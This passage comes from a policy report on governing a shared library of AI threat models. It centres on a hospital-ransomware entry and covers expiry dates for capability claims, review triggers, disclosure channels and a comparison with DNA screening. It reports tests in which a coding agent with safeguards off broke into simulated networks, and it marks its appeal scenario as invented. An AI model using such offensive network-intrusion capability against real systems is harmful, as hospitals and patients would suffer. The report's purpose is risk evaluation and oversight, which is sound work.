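| | L | T | Average age | Worst age | Growth by average age, D = 4.7 | Growth by average age, D = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standard | 24 | 60 | 54 | 84 | About 2,900 times | About 110 times |
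| Twice-yearly security library | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Continuously edited database | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

The first row assumes ISO's 24-month planning track and a revision after five years. The second uses the six months between releases of MITRE's ATT&CK, but the two months for drafting and approval are a guess. The third uses METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page whose change log lists fifteen sets of new measurements between March 2025 and May 2026, about one a month. Each evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks.

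The figure of 2,900 is not a reliable forecast, since a trend this steep may not continue for four and a half years. But even at the slower rate, a claim about coding agents in a formal standard would be useless for most of the standard's life. A library updated twice a year is tolerable for the average reader but rather poor for someone who consults it just before a release.

The database does best, but its updates are irregular, so its worst case can be worse than the table shows. METR once went more than ten weeks without adding a measurement, and it doesn't promise to cover every model. A custodian that copied this approach would need to commit to testing particular agents.

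By the same formula, cutting a month from drafting and approval makes the evidence a month younger on average, while cutting a month from the gap between releases makes it only half a month younger. If the custodian releases entries twice a year and wants the evidence to average less than 4.7 months old, it has about seven weeks to draft and approve each entry. AISI was faster with GPT-6.2 Astra, publishing its results 18 days after it finished testing on 13 November, though by then the model had been on sale for about two weeks.

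### Dates and expiry dates

The custodian can revise some fields less often than others. The harm, the gang's motive and the general stages of the attack change slowly enough for a fully reviewed release twice a year. The step where AI helps, the evidence rating and the test results belong in a separate record that the custodian can revise within days.

Every claim in that record should give the model and checkpoint, the test dates and the conditions. "AI agents can break into well-protected networks" leaves out too much. A better version would be "In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into a simulated network with no active defenders in 12 of 12 runs." That sentence will still be true in ten years, and readers can judge how much it matters.

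The conditions should include how much computing the model could use. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) for each task in its standard set, but has allowed up to 100 million on its simulated networks. It thinks performance on those networks would probably keep improving with even more tokens. A model that fails under the smaller limit might succeed under the larger one.

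Claims that agents can't do something need an expiry date most, because a later agent may succeed. If the custodian can tolerate one doubling in task length, such a claim should expire 4.7 months after the test, not 4.7 months after publication. If drafting and approval take two months, the claim would have less than three months left when it is published. The custodian could leave an expired claim online for reference, but a developer shouldn't be able to cite it as a reason to skip a test.

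A finding that an agent can do something stays true for longer, but who can use the agent will change. If freely downloadable models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, as they were in the summer, the gang could download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027, and OpenAI's safeguards would no longer apply. The AI Security Institute cautions that its comparison of open and closed models doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A claim that only a closed model's customers have this ability should therefore expire in March, when the custodian can check whether the gap has held.

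### Events that should prompt a review

Expiry dates account for gradual change, but some news requires an earlier review, so the custodian also needs a list of events that trigger one. A review may not lead to any changes.

| Trigger | Example | What to check in the hospital entry |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Two models solve Zero Energy | Whether the gang still needs skills of its own |
| Developer's report | OpenAI warns about an unreleased model | Whether to run the hospital test before the model goes on sale |
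| Incident | Criminals use a coding agent against a real hospital (invented) | Whether the actor and steps match what happened |
| New checkpoint | A later Mythos Preview completes Cooling Tower | Whether earlier failures still count as evidence |
| Error in a test | METR corrects a statistical mistake in March 2026 | Which claims relied on the faulty figures |

The Zero Energy result has already prompted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to urge organisations to do a similar review of their own risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

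Developers can often give an earlier warning than outside testers. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its upcoming Astra model. Its earlier models had reached only "High". A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. A custodian that treated this announcement as a trigger could have started work on the hospital entry months before AISI published its results.

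### A proposed early warning system

OpenAI chose to publish its warning, but a custodian can't rely on every developer to do the same. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a regular route for such reports. It defines a dual-use capability as one that could seriously threaten public safety or security but may also help defenders, such as skill at finding software flaws.

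The proposal borrows from software security, where researchers who find a flaw often tell the people who can fix it before they tell the public. Developers and independent researchers would report worrying capabilities to a coordinator inside the US government. Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", mainly agencies responsible for a particular danger, to give them as much time as possible to prepare.

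In one of the proposal's worked examples, which is close to the hospital case, a developer finds a new hacking ability in a model before release, and the government and AI companies use it to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. If the library's custodian were on the coordinator's distribution list, a report of that discovery would also trigger a review of the hospital entry.

The main practical difficulty is deciding what to report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies worried about liability might then report everything and swamp the coordinator, or keep quiet if they doubted that the law would protect them. The library could help by specifying what to report, since "Tell us if an unskilled team with your agent reaches the clinical systems" is much easier to follow than a request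 to report anything dangerous.

The proposal doesn't seem to have led to a coordinator. It was meant to build on a reporting requirement in President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. The Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange covers some of the same information, but only among its six members. In 2026, Hersman proposed a fusion center, and Rosen and Covino proposed an intelligence hub. Both would create channels much like the one O'Brien and colleagues described, which suggests the gap remains. For now, the custodian would have to negotiate its own reporting agreements with developers.

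### Which claims to recheck

A custodian that monitored every possible source of triggers would have too much to read. AISI alone published about forty posts between January and October 2026, and few of them have much to do with hospitals.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) describes the results of a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem. Participants recommended keeping a list of the assumptions behind each risk model, with the evidence for each and how confident the experts are in it. When news arrives, the maintainers can see which assumptions it affects. The hospital entry's list might include the assumptions that the gang needs help to move through the network, that an agent costs less than a hired expert, and that nobody watches the network at night. The Zero Energy result is relevant to only the first two.

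The participants didn't agree on how often to update risk models, but they generally agreed that new evidence should trigger updates and that a fixed calendar isn't enough. With a calendar alone, maintainers update too rarely when capabilities are changing quickly and waste effort when they aren't.

Checking whether a risk model is right is harder than keeping it current. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, and that the purpose of the models is to avoid waiting for them to happen. They suggest testing parts of a model instead. The uplift test in the hospital entry would test the step where AI helps, but it couldn't show how many gangs would attempt the attack.

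Maintainers can also change one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. If doubling the number of gangs barely changes the ranking of coding agents by danger, an error in that number matters little for the ranking. If a small change in a gang's chance of success turns a tolerable risk into an alarming one, testers should study that chance first. These checks can show that a model is fragile, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

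Most risk models describe a single moment, while real attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. Modellers could include those reactions, but each one would add more guesses. Jackson and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, which is to replace the models often, perhaps building them from shared parts. If ten entries used the same description of how an agent moves through a network, the custodian could update all ten at once, though any mistake in it would also affect all ten. ATT&CK is a good starting point for shared parts in cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent for manipulation, loss of control, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

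This is expert opinion, and several of the paper's authors also helped develop the two modelling methods it compares. But the advice on updating would apply to either method. The most worrying point was the participants' fear that both risk modelling and AI testing had too little money and too few people to keep up.

### Revising quickly without weakening review

Frequent revision also has drawbacks. Reviewers have less time for each change and may stop reading carefully. Developers also need a stable target, because a test with human teams takes weeks to organise. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit partly for stability. The limit understates what models can do, but it lets AISI compare results over time.

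Companies could also use frequent small edits to change the bar for concern without outsiders noticing. Suppose a developer's agent is due for the hospital test in February, and in January the custodian raises the bar from six extra teams to seven in the ninth minor revision of the winter. The developer's staff would notice, but the hospital's security manager would probably have stopped reading the revisions after the third.

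Version numbers can prevent most of this if they separate evidence from rules. A new test result would change version 1.3 to 1.4 after a quick check by two reviewers. A change to the actor, the steps, the test or the bar would require version 2.0. The custodian could publish that only after full review and public comment, in one of two scheduled releases a year, so outsiders would know when to prepare. A 90-day comment period, like the one NIST set for its draft guide on measuring uplift, would be about right for version 2.0 but far too slow for a new test result.

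Each developer would state which version it had tested against, and the custodian would keep every old version online. METR already does something similar by keeping two versions of its measurements and logging its corrections. But its log entry for the March 2026 mistake is a single sentence, and the custodian should also list the claims each correction affects.

When news is urgent, the custodian could attach an emergency notice to the entry without rewriting it. After the Zero Energy result, the custodian might use one to warn developers not to assume that the gang needs to understand the hospital's network. The notice could suspend a reassuring claim but not change the bar, and it would lapse after 60 days unless the full panel adopted it.

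If notices can only make entries more cautious, rivals and campaigners could use them to cause trouble for a developer. A false alarm could delay a product by two months, so the rule on declaring interests should cover anyone who asks for a notice, and the custodian should publish its reasons. Such a delay is still less harmful than leaving a false reassurance in place until the next release, which could be six months away in a twice-yearly library.

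## Dividing the work among several bodies: a worked example

In biosecurity, an industry group, a government, a standards body and a nonprofit already work on preventing the misuse of synthetic DNA. Laboratories buy this DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could order pieces of a dangerous virus from them. A careful supplier therefore compares each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and checks who the customer is.

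### How four bodies screen DNA orders

| Body | What it maintains | Force |
|---|---|---|
| International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group | A screening protocol, and a database of regulated pathogens that it updates every year | Members commit to follow it |
| US government | Rules on where federally funded laboratories may buy DNA | A condition of research funding |
| ISO | ISO 20688-2, a standard for making synthetic DNA that includes basic screening requirements | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
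| IBBIS, a nonprofit | The Common Mechanism, free open-source screening software | Voluntary |

The industry group was a second attempt. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a consortium from 2006 that relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed a fully automated check against a list of dangerous sequences. It was cheaper and faster than having experts examine suspicious orders, but less thorough. Critics objected, and the companies withdrew the plan by September. Both then helped found the IGSC, whose protocol requires an expert to review any match.

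The four bodies depend on one another. The IGSC builds its database from governments' lists of controlled pathogens, and its 2024 protocol incorporates US guidance, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that the 2024 US rules let suppliers choose their own screening software, so a small company could use IBBIS's free tool. An international working group proposed that tool in 2020, and *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that IBBIS became its long-term home in February 2024. NIST chairs the American group that contributes to the ISO committee. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC.

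For years, though, no body was responsible for the hardest job, which was listing the dangerous sequences that come from organisms no government regulates. Suppliers wanted to know which of these sequences to look for, but in 2010 the US health department declined to provide a database because it thought the task technically infeasible. The IGSC's 2024 protocol still had no universal list to rely on. The US government gave the job to NIST in November 2026.

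### When the American rules came up for revision

The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) built on voluntary guidance from the health department. The department had promised in 2010 to review that guidance regularly, but according to Epstein and colleagues, the government made no concerted effort to do so until 2018. That review stalled, restarted in 2020 and produced new guidance in 2023.

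Under the 2024 framework, suppliers were to screen stretches of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) from April 2025 and stretches of 50 from October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the framework, which left laboratories unsure whether it still applied. In May he ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the official web page, carried a notice that a new version was coming.

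The replacement policy arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) that June, researchers and former White House officials had called for mandatory screening. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027, so the federal requirement to screen 50-nucleotide stretches is delayed by about a year.

The other parts of the system survived the delay. The IGSC had adopted its new protocol in September 2024, with its own plan to move to 50 nucleotides by 2026, and suppliers could still download the nonprofit's software. But neither body could force a careless supplier to screen anything. If a government withdrew its support for a shared AI library, the result would probably be similar. Developers could still read the hospital entry, but those who most needed it could ignore it.

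The new policy divides the work more explicitly. According to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, NIST sets screening standards and tests the screening tools, while the health department, working with the agriculture department, publishes a list of approved suppliers. Previously, the government mostly took suppliers' word that they complied. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, and NIST's duties depend on available money. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the bioengineer Drew Endy told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in a short time without guaranteed funding.

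### Published ways to share responsibility

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares the nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries. It finds that national regulators often require companies to model their risks, while international bodies often set standards for doing so. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, published its first manual on safety management in 2006 and made safety management systems an international requirement in 2013.

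Nuclear power and banking have something close to library entries. A nuclear operator must show that its reactor could survive a predefined set of accidents, such as a major break in a coolant pipe. Banks must test themselves against fixed scenarios, such as a severe recession. Fixing the scenario makes it harder for a company to choose one that suits it, which is also the purpose of the hospital entry. Cybersecurity is closer to AI in subject but is a weaker model, because companies often keep data on breaches private and attackers adapt to new defences.

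The US Navy's submarine safety programme separates design, control of materials, and construction and testing, so that inspectors can check each one independently. Its certifiers accept only verifiable evidence, which excludes estimates of probability. A threat model library couldn't be that strict, because nobody can verify how many gangs will attack hospitals next year. But it could have one body write an entry and another run its test.

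For AI, Touzet and colleagues sketch one possible arrangement. Regulators would require risk modelling, developers would do it under international guidelines, and independent experts would audit the results. Regulators would then compare the estimated risk with a limit set in advance. The paper leaves open who would audit, whether the results should be public, and whether AI needs an international body like the ones for aviation and nuclear power. A shared library would change one part of this plan. Developers would no longer choose which attacker to model, but they would still estimate how much their agents help that attacker.

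RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to enforce rules once they exist, drawing on seven American compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It covers security standards, which protect AI models from theft and tampering, so the results apply to threat models only by analogy. It rates government-enforced standards highest for security and compliance, but also most burdensome for industry. Industry-led certification rates "medium-low" for both security and compliance, and self-regulation with some government help rates lowest on both.

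RAND's intermediate option is to authorise developers to sell to the federal government. The new DNA policy also uses federal money as leverage, and it has the weakness RAND predicts, which is that anyone who doesn't need the money can stay out. According to Mitch and colleagues, a regime needs well-resourced leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and penalties. A library supplies only some of the requirements. Even with a perfect hospital entry, somebody else would have to check that developers had run the test properly.

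### Who does what

In this example, a nonprofit is the custodian and is responsible for the whole library. Other bodies do the jobs for which they have better information or more authority.

| Job | Who does it | Who can block or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Anyone | Nobody, but the nonprofit can refuse with reasons within 14 days |
| Writing | The nonprofit | A developer can withhold evidence, and the entry will record that it did |
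| Reviewing | A panel of nine, with at most two people from assessed firms | Any four members |
| Assigning tiers | A reviewer who did not write the entry | A government institute can hold back a detail for 30 days |
| Releasing | The nonprofit | Nobody, once the panel has approved the entry |
| Revising | Two reviewers for new evidence, the full panel for new rules | Either reviewer, or any four panel members |
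| Retiring | The full panel | Any four members |
| Settling disputes | An appeal panel that neither the nonprofit nor developers appoint | Nobody, and the panel has six weeks to rule |

Three other bodies have supporting roles. An ISO/IEC committee standardises the seven fields but does not decide what goes in them. AISI runs the hospital test because it already builds simulated networks. The EU's AI Office decides whether to endorse the library for use under the code of practice.

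### The hospital entry from proposal to revision

Suppose this arrangement is running by January 2027. All the dates and results below are invented.

On 11 January a hospital's security manager proposes an entry on the five criminals. The nonprofit accepts the proposal two weeks later and publishes a draft on 8 March. The draft sets the threshold for concern at five extra teams out of twenty. Two developers say the threshold is too low, and the hospital's insurers want it lowered to four. Comments close on 6 June, and the nonprofit publishes a reply to each comment.

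The panel approves the entry on 21 June by seven votes to two, with both members from assessed firms voting against. A government institute then objects to a sentence about which hospital systems take longest to restore. The nonprofit holds back that sentence for 30 days while a reviewer decides whether to move it to the restricted annex, and releases the rest of the entry as version 1.0 on 1 July.

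AISI runs the test over the summer with an agent that is already on sale, so it doesn't need permission from the developer or the US government. On 6 September it reports that nine of twenty teams succeeded with the agent and three of twenty without it. The difference of six is above the threshold. Two reviewers check the report, and the nonprofit releases version 1.1 on 20 September.

A week later the agent's developer appeals. It argues that the gang could hire a consultant instead, and that the result might be luck. The second argument has some merit. If the agent made no difference and twelve of the forty teams were going to succeed anyway, nine or more of them would end up in the agent's group by chance about 4% of the time. That probability is low, but the result is still a fairly weak basis for delaying a valuable product.

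The appeal panel rules on 8 November, and version 1.1 stays in force until then. The panel rejects the argument about the consultant for now, because the published test compared teams using the agent with teams that had no outside help, and the developer hadn't objected during the comment period. But it orders AISI to repeat the test with a third group of teams that can pay a consultant. It also decides, before anyone sees new results, that AISI must combine the old and new figures for the two original groups.

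AISI reports again on 10 January 2028. Eight of twenty teams succeed with the agent, compared with four without help and six with a consultant. Taken alone, the difference of four between the agent and no help would have cleared the developer. Across both trials, 17 of 40 teams succeed with the agent and 7 of 40 without help. That is exactly five extra teams in every twenty, so the agent just reaches the bar. Chance would produce a combined gap at least that large in the agent's favour a little over 1% of the time. If the panel hadn't decided in advance whether to combine the results, each side would now be arguing for the calculation that suited it.

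The nonprofit adds the results to version 1.2, along with the developer's dissent. The consultant's clients did slightly better than teams with no help and slightly worse than teams with the agent, but groups of twenty are too small to settle either comparison. Making the consultant the official baseline would alter the test, so that change would have to wait for version 2.0.

This process takes almost six months to produce version 1.0 and more than eight to add a test result, which is slow for coding agents. Public comment takes up half of the first six months, but developers can start using the draft in March. The nonprofit could also let AISI begin recruiting teams during the comment period, as long as nobody runs the test before the panel has set the bar.

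### How the ranking depends on the weights

Two other arrangements would divide the work differently. In a government-led version, an institute would be the custodian, and developers and nonprofits would advise it. In a consortium-led version, the Frontier Model Forum would write and release entries, and outside auditors would review them. The table scores all three arrangements from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) on the six tests for a custodian. The scores are illustrative, and a reasonable person could change any of them by a point.

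| Test | Nonprofit-led | Government-led | Consortium-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Access to secrets | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Independence | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Legitimacy | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Stable funding | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| **Expertise and speed count triple** | 33 | 34 | 36 |
| **Secrets count four times, expertise double** | 29 | 39 | 31 |
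| **Independence and legitimacy count triple** | 35 | 30 | 24 |

With equal weights, the three bodies are practically tied. Someone who cares most about keeping up with coding agents would choose the consortium and put the nonprofit last, while someone who expects developers to dispute every entry would put the nonprofit first and the consortium last. For pathogens, where secret intelligence matters most, the government is clearly the best choice.

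The consortium would lose its lead on coding agents to the government if its speed score fell from 5 to 4, which would reduce its total to 33. Adding up scores also lets a very fast custodian make up for having almost no independence. Anyone who thinks some failings are disqualifying should set minimum scores before adding them up. A minimum of 2 for independence would remove the consortium and leave the other two only a point apart on coding agents.

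### Signs that the arrangement is failing

Outsiders should not have to rely on the custodian's own account to tell whether the library is working. The thresholds in this table are suggestions.

| Sign | What to check | When to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Stale entries | Claims past their expiry date | More than one in ten |
| Unexplained deletions | Differences between saved copies and the current library | Any change without a published reason |
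| One dominant funder | The custodian's accounts and funding agreements | More than 30% from one source |
| Developers ignoring the library | Whether reports on new models name the entry and version tested | Fewer than half do so after two years |
| Jobs without an owner | Proposals, tests and appeals past their deadlines | Any more than 30 days late |

A developer could name the right version and still run the test badly. Similarly, a DNA supplier could screen every order with software that misses half the dangerous ones. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) therefore sets separate goals for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic trials. Another goal is for legitimate customers to be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily.

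The library needs equivalents of all three goals. Outside testers could repeat a sample of developers' tests each year and publish how often their results differed. They could also send the custodian an invented incident report, with its director's prior agreement, to see how long it took to reach the right reviewers. The custodian should count how many products an entry delayed that later proved harmless, because developers will stop using a library that raises too many false alarms.

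### Who answers for a mistake

The main drawback of sharing the work is that nobody may feel responsible for the result. Suppose criminals use the agent to shut down a hospital in October 2027, while the developer's appeal is pending. The developer says it was waiting for the ruling. The nonprofit says it published a warning in September, AISI says it only ran the test, and the AI Office says it hadn't yet endorsed the library. All four are right, which leaves the hospital with nobody to hold to account.

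Dividing the work can also hide a danger. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, warns that someone could buy many short DNA fragments from different suppliers and join them. No supplier would see the whole order. In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would look for related orders across companies. The library's custodian needs a similar overview. If a developer notices a gang asking its AI agent about hospital software, and an intelligence agency hears that the same gang is recruiting, neither may think its own information justifies revising the library.

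Deadlines with a fallback would help. For example, if AISI hadn't started the hospital test by August, the nonprofit could publish the reason and pay another laboratory to run it. Officials revising the DNA rules had a deadline but no fallback, so when they missed it, everyone else waited. The nonprofit's director should also publish a yearly list of missed deadlines, including the nonprofit's own, and name the body responsible for each.

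It would also help to split fewer jobs between bodies. The nonprofit should write, release and revise the entries itself, because an error could start at any of these stages and a single team can trace it fastest. Other bodies should review entries and settle disputes, since the purpose of both jobs is to catch the nonprofit's mistakes. If the hospital entry turned out to be wrong, the nonprofit's director would have to explain why, even if AISI had run the test and the panel had approved the text.
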